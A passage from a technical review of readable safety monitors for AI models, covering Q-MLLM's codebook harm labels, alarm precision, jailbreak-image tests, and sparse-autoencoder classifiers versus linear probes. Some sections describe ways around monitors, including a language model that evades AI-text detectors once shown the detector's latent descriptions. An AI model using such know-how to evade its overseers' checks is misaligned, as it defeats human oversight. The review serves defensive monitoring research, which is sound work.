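$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{patch}} + L_{\text{image}}) + 0.1\,\lVert \tilde h - c \rVert_2^2$$

L_LM measures how badly the language model predicts the caption from the patch codes. L_patch and L_image are the codebook and commitment losses for the two codebooks. The last term is the *caption-alignment loss*, where h̃ is the picture's whole-image code and c is the vector the language model computes for the caption in its final layer. This loss pulls pictures with similar captions towards similar codes. For example, pictures of a revolver in a drawer and a rifle on a wall look quite different, but both captions are likely to mention a gun. Zhao and colleagues then froze the codebooks and trained the language model on 665,000 conversations about pictures.

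The harm labels come from a separate calibration set of about 50 images for each of seven categories (pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes) and 500 neutral images. These images come from public collections that don't overlap with the test data. For each code k, P(c | k) is the share of its calibration images that belong to category c. The code's label is

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c P(c \mid k) & \text{if } \max_c P(c \mid k) > 0.6 \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

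A code assigned to 8 gun images and 4 neutral ones has a gun share of 0.67, so its label is "gun". When a user submits a picture, the system looks up the label of the picture's whole-image code. If the label is harmful, the system replies with a warning and doesn't pass the picture to the language model. Otherwise, it passes the patch codes to the model.

The rule can label a code neutral even when every image assigned to it is harmful. For example, if a code collects only five gun images and five knife images, each category has a share of 0.5, so the code counts as neutral. Adding up the shares of the harmful categories before applying the threshold would fix this. The published procedure also labels only the codes assigned to at least one calibration image, so it is unclear what the system does with the rest.

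### What a share of 0.6 means

Twelve images are too few to estimate a code's share of gun images precisely. If 8 of the 12 show guns, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.39 to 0.86, so the code could easily belong below the threshold. A code with 27 gun images and 2 neutral ones is much safer to use as an alarm, because its interval is 0.78 to 0.98.

Most of Q-MLLM's harmful codes seem to be of the safer kind. Zhao and colleagues repeated the labelling with five randomly drawn calibration sets and thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. On average, the system stopped 76.7% of harmful images at the lowest threshold and 75.7% at the highest. The threshold made little difference because most categories concentrate on one or two codes. For example, over half of the blood images share a single code, and the same is true of insulting gestures.

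The threshold is harder to interpret than it looks, because the share depends on how many images of each kind the builder put into the calibration set. Suppose a fraction a of gun images and a fraction b of neutral images land on a code, and no other harmful images do. With 50 gun images and 500 neutral ones, the share is

$$\frac{50a}{50a + 500b}$$

which exceeds 0.6 when a is more than 15 times b. In the example with 8 and 4 images, a is 16% and b is 0.8%, so the code passes. With 5,000 neutral images, the same code would collect about 40 of them, and its gun share would drop to 17%.

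Real traffic contains far fewer guns than a calibration set does. If 1 image in 1,000 shows a gun, the chance that an image on this code shows one is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.16}{0.001 \times 0.16 + 0.999 \times 0.008} \approx 0.02$$

About 98% of the alarms from this code would therefore be wrong. Even for the code with 27 gun images and 2 neutral ones, 88% of the alarms would be wrong.

A sample of 500 neutral images is also too small to show that a code rarely raises false alarms. Even if none of the 500 are assigned to the code, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If a code catches 54% of gun images and 1 image in 1,000 shows a gun, a builder would need roughly 5,500 harmless images, none of them assigned to the code, to be confident that at least half of its alarms are right. Harmless images are easy to collect, so calibration sets should contain many more of them.

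### Results on harmful photographs

The main test used 10,631 photographs from a dataset of harmful objects and 5,600 pornographic images. Zhao and colleagues asked each system to describe each image and had GPT-4o judge whether the reply contained harmful content. Q-MLLM's *defence success rate*, the share of harmful images that didn't lead to a harmful reply, averaged 75.9% across the seven categories. Its *false positive rate*, the share of neutral images that it treated as harmful, was 3.6%.

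The closest competitor was SafeCLIP, a detector from Zhao, Li and colleagues' *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025). It averaged 66.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. In the table, "right category" is how often each system's detector assigned an image to the correct category, regardless of what the language model then did.

| Images | Q-MLLM, defence success | SafeCLIP, defence success | Q-MLLM, right category | SafeCLIP, right category |
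|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 92.3% | 87.2% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Knives | 83.1% | 65.2% | 78.4% | 68.6% |
| Guns | 81.0% | 65.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Alcohol | 76.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% | 97.9% |
| Cigarettes | 70.9% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 88.6% |
| Blood | 65.3% | 67.9% | 55.6% | 76.9% |
| Insulting gestures | 62.9% | 62.3% | 61.1% | 89.5% |
| Neutral | – | – | 96.4% | 94.2% |

Q-MLLM's results vary widely around the average. It stops nearly all pornography but lets through more than a third of the blood images and insulting gestures. Ordinary image guards can be even less consistent. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard3-Vision had an F1 score of 0.1875 on violence and only 0.0025 on weapons.

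These tests define "harmful" broadly. GPT-4o was instructed to count any mention of a visible knife, drink or cigarette as a violation. LLaVA-1.5, the model whose design Q-MLLM follows, had a defence success rate of 1.0%, which mostly means that it described the pictures when asked. A labelled codebook would let an operator who doesn't mind photographs of beer relabel the alcohol codes as neutral without retraining.

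The defence success rate is just the alarm's recall, as Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of the images by category shows. Of the blood images, 34.7% were assigned codes labelled neutral, and the remaining 65.3% is exactly the defence success rate for blood. The same calculation gives the defence success rate for every category to within 0.1 percentage points. When the whole-image code failed to flag a harmful picture, the language model went on to describe it.

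Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raised defence success on blood only from 65.5% to 65.9%, so most of the missed blood images must map to codes where blood images are a small minority. To catch them, an operator would have to flag codes that contain mostly harmless pictures or retrain the codebook. A detector that gives each picture a continuous score has less of this problem, because an operator can lower its threshold gradually.

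### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an operator receives 100,000 images and 1% of them are harmful, divided equally among the categories. Q-MLLM would flag 759 of the 1,000 harmful images and 3,564 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 18% of its 4,323 alarms would be correct. If 0.1% of the images were harmful, 2% of the alarms would be correct. Raising the labelling threshold to 0.8 would help little, since only about 20% of the alarms would be correct when 1% of the images are harmful.

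An 18% hit rate would be acceptable for a system that passes flagged images to human reviewers, who would then look at 4% of the traffic instead of all of it. But Q-MLLM refuses flagged images outright, so more than four out of five refusals would be for harmless images.

Operators should handle alarms differently depending on the category. In the test, 1.0% of neutral images were assigned alcohol codes, 0.9% pornography codes, 0.8% cigarette codes and 0.6% blood codes. The rate was 0.1% each for knives and insulting gestures, and 0.0% for guns after rounding. If 1 image in 1,000 shows a gun, and fewer than 1 harmless image in 2,000 triggers the gun alarm, about 60% or more of the gun alarms on these images would be correct. If pornography were equally common, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. An operator could reasonably block images that trigger the gun alarm and send those that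 trigger the pornography alarm to a reviewer.

These estimates depend on which harmless images the test included. The Q-MLLM paper repeats SafeCLIP's results unchanged, so it presumably used the same neutral images, which Zhao and colleagues took partly from an existing set labelled neutral and partly from 4,000 they collected with the help of GPT-4V. Images selected for being neutral probably include few harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as pictures of toy guns or someone chopping onions. The SafeCLIP paper mentions a man cooking dinner with a knife as a neutral scene that is hard to distinguish from a harmful one. A recipe website could therefore see a false alarm rate for knives far above the 0.1% found in the test.

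### Where the improvement comes from

Zhao and colleagues credit caption alignment for Q-MLLM's lead over SafeCLIP. They also mention that Q-MLLM rejects flagged images directly, and this difference could explain the entire lead.

SafeCLIP uses the same whole-image vector from CLIP but doesn't quantize it. It compares the vector with five short descriptions of each category, such as "Weapon photo" for guns, and converts the similarities into probabilities. If the average probability for a harmful category exceeds 0.6, SafeCLIP flags the picture and adds an instruction to the user's request, telling the language model to check for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. If the language model doesn't refuse a harmful picture, the result counts as a failure even though SafeCLIP flagged the picture correctly.

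A test in the SafeCLIP paper gives an idea of how often this happens. When Zhao and colleagues added the instruction to every request, flagged or not, LLaVA-1.5 had a defence success rate of 84.9% and wrongly refused 86.7% of neutral images. If the instruction has the same effect on flagged images, SafeCLIP must have flagged about 66.8/0.849 = 79% of the harmful images and 3.2/0.867 = 3.7% of the neutral ones. Refusing every flagged image outright would then have given SafeCLIP a slightly higher defence success rate than Q-MLLM's 75.9%, at nearly the same false positive rate. This is a rough estimate, since the language model may be more likely to refuse the images SafeCLIP flags.

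Averaged over the seven harmful categories and the neutral one, classification using Q-MLLM's codes was correct for 74.5% of images, compared with 86.4% for SafeCLIP. On alcohol, the codes were right 70.5% of the time and SafeCLIP 97.9%, yet Q-MLLM had the better defence success rate in that category. A small neural network trained on the unquantized vector with labelled examples reached 88.7%.

SafeCLIP's 86.4% somewhat overstates its performance because it comes from the best of four settings. With ten descriptions per category instead of five, the average was 81.1%. SafeCLIP also misclassified more neutral images than Q-MLLM did (5.8% against 3.6%), and a detector that flags images more readily will catch more harmful ones. Still, the gap of 12 percentage points is large, and knives are the only harmful category where the codes were more accurate than SafeCLIP.

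Zhao and colleagues do not measure what caption alignment and quantization each contribute. That would require training the system with and without the alignment loss, then classifying its whole-image vectors before and after quantization, and neither comparison appears in the paper or its appendices. The closest test they report uses a version of Q-MLLM built on InstructBLIP, a multimodal model with a different vision encoder. This version had a defence success rate of 62.8% and a false positive rate of 6.6%, both worse than SafeCLIP's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, whose vectors match text less closely than CLIP's do. If they are right, much of Q-MLLM's performance comes from CLIP's original training.

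A gun alarm means only that the image was assigned a whole-image code whose calibration images were mostly of guns. The language model never receives this code, so the alarm isn't evidence that the model recognised a gun or was about to generate harmful text.

The alarm part of Q-MLLM is best seen as a readable classifier that runs beside the model. It is quite easy to read because an auditor has only one or two main codes to check for most harmful categories. Based on the available figures, though, the quantization that makes the alarms readable probably makes them less accurate.

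### The cost for ordinary questions

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-MLLM with LLaVA-1.5 on general benchmarks. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, Q-MLLM's average F1 score over three sets of questions was 78.9, compared with 83.3 for LLaVA-1.5. Q-MLLM also scored lower on MM-Vet, which covers a range of visual tasks (27.9 versus 29.2), but higher on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions (66.2% versus 61.2% accuracy).

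Quantization removes information, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise. According to the paper, Q-MLLM uses Llama 2 and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the language model may account for some of the difference in either direction. The drop on POPE would be expected if patch codes merge similar-looking objects. Q-MLLM's POPE average rose to 83.9 with extra training data, but LLaVA-1.5 didn't get the same data, so this doesn't show that the codes don't hurt performance.

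The codebooks add little computing time. Training the codebooks took 15.5 GPU hours, compared with 14.8 for the same stage of LLaVA-1.5, and the time per answer rose from 1.13 to 1.18 seconds.

Any loss of quality in answers about unflagged pictures comes from the patch codes, which are meant to protect the model against manipulated images. An operator who only wants the alarm could avoid this loss by keeping the whole-image codebook and feeding the language model its usual continuous vectors.

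### Manipulated images

Zhao and colleagues tested Q-MLLM on four collections of images prepared to make a model comply with written requests it would otherwise refuse. One collection came at three strengths, so it supplied three of the six results. Q-MLLM's defence success rate averaged 98.4%, compared with 92.1% for the best competing defence and 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Q-MLLM scored 100% at all three strengths of that collection and 97.5%, 96.6% and 96.5% on the other collections. The 97.5% reflects one failure in 40 requests, and Q-MLLM complied with that request even without an image.

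Without any images, Q-MLLM refused between 97.5% and 100% of the requests in three of these collections, so adding the manipulated images hardly changed its behaviour. The patch codes may have removed the manipulation. But in two of the collections the harmful content is openly visible, as text or generated pictures. For these, the whole-image code may have raised an alarm, or the patch codes may have made the content harder to recognise. The published results don't separate these explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the 98.4% is due to the alarm.

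Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the protection to quantization, which interrupts the gradients that some attacks rely on. They say they cannot guarantee robustness against attacks that search without gradients. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that blocking gradients is generally weak evidence of robustness, because such defences often stop a naive attacker but not one who adapts to them.

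Results on other image codebooks give more reason for caution, because quantization by itself gave the tested systems almost no protection against attacks. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested UniTok, which turns images into codes from several codebooks. Its average accuracy on three image collections fell from 84.1% to 0.0% when an attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A multimodal model built on UniTok fell from 66.9% to 10.0% on questions about pictures.

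That study did not test Q-MLLM, whose codebooks are built on a frozen CLIP encoder and may have different weaknesses. But the study does show that making an image representation discrete is not enough to make it robust.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned UniTok's encoder to give stable outputs on manipulated images, while keeping the codebook fixed. Accuracy under the same manipulation rose from 0.0% to 60.3%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 84.1% to 82.4%. Training against stronger manipulation gave 65.1% on manipulated images and 77.8% on ordinary ones. Because the codebook is fixed, a monitor's labels might still be valid after fine-tuning, but a builder would have to check by running the calibration images through the new encoder.

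They also found that in two models that represent each image with 128 patch codes, manipulation changed about 125 of them on average, even when it failed to change the model's answer. An alarm that looks for particular codes could therefore miss an image that the model still recognizes. After the fine-tuning, the codes stayed largely the same.

Q-MLLM does not measure how often a harmful photograph would still reach a flagged code after someone had altered it to avoid detection, which is the most relevant test of its alarms. The harmful photographs behind the 75.9% were all unmodified, and the tests with manipulated images measured whether the model would comply with a harmful request. The 75.9% is therefore best treated as an estimate for users who aren't trying to get past the monitor.

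### Harm that depends on the request

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studies dangers that arise only from the picture and the request together, so no image code can reveal them. It uses pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ only in one word of the request or one small region of the picture. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture to be safe, it still correctly answered a question about the changed detail. The model had registered the detail but had not connected it to the request.

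The same work found a layer of the language model where a single direction in the activations determines the safety verdict, whether the text or the picture changes. A monitor for dangers that arise from a picture and a request together would probably have to read activations near that layer. A codebook could in principle be placed there too, but its codes would have to represent combinations of pictures and requests, and 128 codes seem unlikely to be enough.

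Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Q-MLLM, or another monitor that assigns harm labels to image codes in this way. The image-safety detectors that *FVH-Bench* (2026) lists are mostly vision-language models fine-tuned to judge pictures. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) finds that simple linear classifiers can detect unsafe inputs early in generation from an image generator's internal activations, but it uses the continuous activations directly rather than discrete codes. Other researchers build detectors on SAE latents. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes the codebook itself so that a generator produces fewer harmful pictures.

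## Comparing a readable monitor with a plain classifier

An operator can trace each of Q-MLLM's alarms to a code, but the codes probably made those alarms less accurate. SAE monitors raise the same concern. A builder who has labelled harmful images could train an ordinary classifier on the model's activations, so an SAE monitor is worth building only if its benefits justify the extra work of training a dictionary and naming its entries. Researchers have compared the two several times, mostly on text, with conflicting results.

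### Building the monitor and its rival

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built SAE classifiers with a recipe that would also suit a monitor. They ran labelled examples through a language model and its SAE, then ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between the two classes. For a monitor, the score of latent i would be

$$g_i = \left|\, \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}} \right|$$

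They kept the latents with the largest differences, either 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. It gives each latent a weight w and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i z_i\Big)$$

Here I is the set of chosen latents, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The monitor's builder would then use separate examples to choose a threshold for p that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate.

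A model computes a separate activation for every token or image patch, so the builder also has to combine them into one score, a step called *pooling*. In text, the simplest choice is to read only the last token. Other options are to take each latent's maximum or sum over all positions. In a picture with 576 patches, a knife that covers four of them hardly changes the average but can determine the maximum.

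The natural rival is a linear probe, which is the same logistic regression trained on the raw activation h. It should get the same labels, layer and pooling, and as much tuning. The SAE computes its latents from h, so they can't contain information that h lacks. If a linear probe with weights u reads the reconstruction ĥ instead, its score is

$$u \cdot \hat h = \sum_i (u \cdot d_i)\, z_i + u \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

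where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. This is just a weighted sum of the latents. With enough training data, a raw probe can therefore beat a classifier on latents only by using the reconstruction error, or because the builder kept too few latents. SAE classifiers have a possible advantage of their own. A handful of meaningful latents leaves less room to fit accidents in the training data, so they might do better when labels are scarce or when the inputs change.

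### Two tests that favoured the plain probe

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for that advantage in 113 yes-or-no text tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. To imitate a practitioner choosing among methods, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then added SAE classifiers to the choices and checked whether test results improved.

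The study measured *AUC*, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly.

SAE classifiers had no meaningful advantage on average, even under harder conditions that should have suited them better. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Newer SAE designs brought at most a small improvement, which was not statistically significant.

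SAE classifiers also tended to do worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. In one task, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it never fired on the French phrase. An image latent for knives could fail on drawings in the same way if it fires mostly on photographs.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the test closest to a harmful-content monitor. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to recognise users asking for something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 examples from different collections. The test set included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request to repeat a passage in capital letters.

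A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this shifted test set, and no single latent matched it. Classifiers with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but did worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Linear probes were trained on the SAE's reconstructions to find out what the SAE had lost. Their AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the raw activations for familiar requests, but 0.048 lower for shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the second gap to 0.039. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that mattered mainly when the inputs changed. A builder who tests an SAE monitor only on familiar images could easily miss this kind of loss.

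Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts. An SAE may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as real signs of harm, so training a classifier on few latents would not favor the right ones. Their results and other groups' negative findings led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

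### How baselines change the result

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their tasks included screening for harmful prompts and detecting toxic text in five languages. They summed each latent's values across all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on the results. These classifiers had F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat both a word-count method and a probe on raw activations.

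However, that probe read only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token. An insult early in a comment adds directly to a latent's total, but the probe can detect it only if the model has carried that information forward to the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters. When both methods read only the last token, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. They then gave the raw activations a comparable advantage with an *attention-pooled probe*, which learns where to look:

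$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_r e^{q \cdot h_r}}$$

The learned vector v measures evidence for the concept at each token, and q determines how much each token counts. With this probe among the alternatives, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The comparison covered 60 tasks, so the drop amounts to about six tasks.

Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers in 2024, on a single dataset. Their baseline used the maximum of each raw activation value across all tokens, which works poorly because a single raw value seldom has a meaning of its own. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the same pattern throughout their project, with promising SAE results disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

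Differences in baselines may not explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams both examined pooling, and that isolating its effect would require comparisons that use the same model, data, latents and classifier. Pooling matters more for some tasks than for others. Smith and colleagues gained little from taking the maximum over tokens, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

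Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written jointly with Rakuten, describes classifiers that detect personal information in text handled by the Japanese company's AI agents. According to Goodfire, SAE classifiers generalised from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. Smith and colleagues saw SAEs do worse under this kind of shift, so the advantage may depend on the task.

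Goodfire also reports that these classifiers perform comparably to having a language model judge each text and cost 15 to 500 times less. A linear probe would also be cheap, so the low cost is not a reason to prefer an SAE. Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

### A smaller detector

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) argue for SAEs because they let a monitor read fewer numbers. Their system, TopicScope, assigns one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare, to each token of a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. For each token, it reads 150 latents from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 4B, or 1,500 numbers in total, compared with 25,600 in the raw activations from the same layers.

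They trained three kinds of small neural network on both inputs. The table gives results for Gemma 3 4B with the latents that best separated the topics. Sizes are in millions of parameters, and the fourth column adds the 3.84 million SAE weights that compute the chosen latents.

| Detector | F1, latents | F1, raw activations | Size with latents, including SAE weights | Size with raw activations |
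|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 96.4 | 96.3 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| Convolutional network | 95.5 | 97.5 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Mallagundla and Patel conclude that detectors don't need the SAE to be accurate, but that those using raw activations must be several times larger to match the accuracy of those using the SAE. Their size comparison leaves out the SAE's own weights. With those weights included, the raw-activation version of the recurrent network is still 3.5 times as large as the SAE version, but for the other two detectors the raw-activation version is only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large.

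The size difference also comes entirely from the input width. A builder could compress the raw activations to 1,500 numbers with a learned linear layer, which would need about as many weights as this part of the SAE. The published comparison uses raw activations only at full width, so it doesn't show that a small detector needs an SAE. When Mallagundla and Patel instead selected the 150 strongest latents separately for each token, the SAE detectors had 14.9 to 42.5 million parameters, more than the raw-activation detectors.

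### Known harms and unknown ones

Peng and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in how researchers use SAEs. In most of the negative results, the SAE has to detect a concept that someone chose in advance. In the successes they describe, researchers use the SAE to find concepts they hadn't specified. For example, researchers used an SAE to look for concepts that predict which headlines attract readers, and one they found was expressing surprise. An ordinary classifier could predict which headlines would do well, but it wouldn't produce a list of reasons.

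Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some newer studies also report good results on known concepts, but other sources support their advice. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. Goodfire's own September 2026 guide, which Mallagundla and Patel cite, advises against using an SAE then.

Known categories such as guns and gore would therefore call for a probe, and SAEs should help most with harms that nobody has labelled. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to detect such harms in text by learning only what safe examples look like. They grouped about 206,000 safe examples by their latents. For a new input, their simpler method finds the nearest group, whose average latent values are μ, and adds up the differences over a set S of frequently active latents:

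$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in S} |z_j - \mu_j|$$

A high score marks the input as unusual. On five language models with at least 8 billion parameters, this method averaged an AUC of 0.904, and a more elaborate version reached 0.909. A standard statistical model of the raw activations got 0.903, so the SAE added almost nothing to accuracy. A linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

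The gap looks larger at a threshold an operator might use. When each method flagged 5% of safe inputs, the simpler SAE method caught 26% to 68% of unsafe ones, depending on the model, while the supervised probe caught over 90%.

An unusual input is also not necessarily harmful. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar collections of harmless text, the simpler method's AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and on three of six models it did worse than guessing. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones raised AUC to at least 0.96, but the detector then requires labels.

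These results don't refute Peng and colleagues, who are more interested in naming concepts than in spotting unusual inputs. The score is a sum over latents, so an auditor could list the ones that contributed most and work out what is new about an input. A statistical model of raw activations doesn't provide such a list. But the list can leave out something important. Swain and Dutta (2026) found in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that some features a model relies on to refuse harmful requests stay inactive even on inputs that should activate them.

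To train a detector of AI-written text, someone can label documents as human or AI-written without knowing which features distinguish them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) took SAE latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and had a language model describe them. They kept only the latents whose descriptions predicted their activations on other documents with a correlation above 0.7, then trained a logistic regression on those latents.

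A classifier that used SAEs further trained on the detection data had an F1 of 91.0 on familiar documents, below the 98.0 of a fine-tuned neural detector. On three unfamiliar collections, the classifier scored between 91.7 and 94.2, while the neural detector scored between 75.2 and 89.3.

The advantage may have little to do with the SAE. The neural detector was a version of Gemma that Dugan and colleagues had fine-tuned to recognise AI text, whereas the SAE classifier used the original Gemma. When they applied SAEs to the fine-tuned version instead, F1 on the hardest collection was 75.4, almost the same as the neural detector's 75.2. Fine-tuning seems to have caused the poor generalisation, so a linear probe on the original model's activations, which the main comparison doesn't include, might have done as well as the SAE classifier.

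Restricting the classifier to well-described latents had little effect on performance with the further-trained SAEs, and F1 on the hardest collection stayed at 92.2. With ready-made SAEs, F1 fell from 88.9 to 80.9. A builder who wants every latent behind an alarm to have a tested description may therefore need to adapt the SAE to the monitor's own data.

### Images and sound

The comparisons described here of SAE classifiers with probes on harmful content all use text, and none of the studies tested sound. Gallifant and colleagues included a preliminary image test, passing activations from the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 through an SAE trained on text. The latents were useful for classifying pictures, but the classes were flowers, Indian dishes and everyday objects.

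In the closest comparison for codes on harmful images, Q-MLLM's codes were less accurate than a small neural network applied to the unquantized vector.

The text results may not carry over to images. Dead latents tend to be more common on vision models, which would put an image SAE at a disadvantage. Pooling could also matter more, since a harmful detail may occupy only a few of several hundred patches. A builder should therefore compare the SAE monitor with an attention-pooled probe on the same patches, and include kinds of images that are absent from the training data of both. The comparison is best made at the false positive rate the operator can accept, because two monitors with the same AUC can detect very different shares of harmful images at that rate.

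### What an auditor gains

If an SAE monitor and a probe are equally accurate, the SAE monitor can still be easier to explain and correct. Suppose it uses three latents, with weights of 2 for "knife", 1 for "person" and 1.5 for "red surface", and raises an alarm when the weighted sum exceeds 3. A photograph of someone cooking in front of a red curtain gives values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The latents contribute 1.8, 0.6 and 1.2, for a total of 3.6, so the monitor raises an alarm. An auditor can see that the total exceeds 3 only because of the curtain, and can remove "red surface" to lower it to 2.4.

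Removing "red surface" can also make the monitor miss real attacks. A picture of a stabbing with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 gives a total of 3.65 with that latent but only 2.3 without it, so the monitor would now miss it. After removing a latent, the builder has to retrain the other weights and check the threshold again. With a linear probe, the builder could add pictures of red kitchens to the training data and retrain, which is nearly as much work but doesn't require anyone to identify the curtain as the cause.

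Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar correction on text, using a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two tasks, keeping the top latent instead of all eight raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that a third task needed all eight. The gains were small compared with the losses the shift had caused.

The best evidence for the value of readability comes from finding shortcuts in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the classifiers they compared, so the SAE contributed to the linear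 probe's near-perfect score.

Plain probes can also reveal shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They later ran an ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. An image auditor could do the same by running a probe over ordinary photographs and looking at the highest-scoring ones.

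An SAE has some advantage here because it can separate several shortcuts that a probe would mix into one score. Dugan and colleagues' detector of AI-written peer reviews had a latent for double colons after bold headings, which fired on 54,293 AI-written reviews and only 11 human ones. An auditor can decide whether that is a legitimate clue or a quirk of the dataset. A single latent can also be less affected by bad labels. In a grammar dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that matched the corrected labels of mislabelled sentences better than a logistic regression did.

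These benefits depend on accurate descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that description might have removed a useful latent.

Average description scores can hide such problems. Suppose 990 latents have a score of 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of inputs, while ten have a score of 0.1 and each fires on half of them. The plain average is 0.89. If each latent is weighted by how often it fires, as Smith and colleagues recommend, the average is 0.23. The weighted average is closer to what an auditor would experience, because the ten poorly described latents would keep turning up. Weighting latents by how much they contribute to alarms would suit a monitor even better.

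Dugan and colleagues tested whether their descriptions of latents predicted the detector's behavior. For each latent, they had a language model rewrite documents to remove only the described feature, then compared the change in the detector's score with the latent's estimated importance. For the well-described latents, the correlation was about 0.8 on peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 on general text. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions they examined were at least somewhat too broad, covering cases where the latent didn't fire.

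Readable latents can also help someone evade the monitor. Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite AI-written documents so that they would pass as human. With a simple prompt, the model fooled the detectors at most 8.7% of the time. When it was given the active latents and their descriptions, and could revise the text three times, it succeeded 60 to 100% of the time. An operator may therefore want to show the list of alarm entries to auditors but not to users.

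The same experiment shows that a language model can make practical use of the descriptions. But none of these studies compared human auditors who had readable latents with those who had a plain classifier. In the earlier human study of codebooks, participants tried to guess a model's answers from word clouds, which is a different task.

A suitable test would give one group a readable monitor and another a plain classifier, with equal accuracy and the same planted faults, such as a gun alarm that responds to shooting ranges. It would measure how many faults each group found, how long they took and how many valid entries they wrongly removed. The group with the plain classifier should also see the images it scores highest, because looking at the highest-scoring examples was enough to expose the punctuation shortcut in text.

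## Removing harmful content by editing the dictionary

Besides raising an alarm, an operator who knows which entries are associated with harm can block any input that activates one of them, as Q-MLLM does. The operator can also edit the entries, if the model uses them in its computation. A third option is to steer the model along the entries' directions, much as Tamkin and colleagues activated codes for football.

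Each edit also tests which directions encode harmful content. If removing a few directions stops a generator from depicting violence and leaves its other images intact, those directions probably represented violence. If every image gets worse, they also encoded something else.

### Projecting harm out of a codebook

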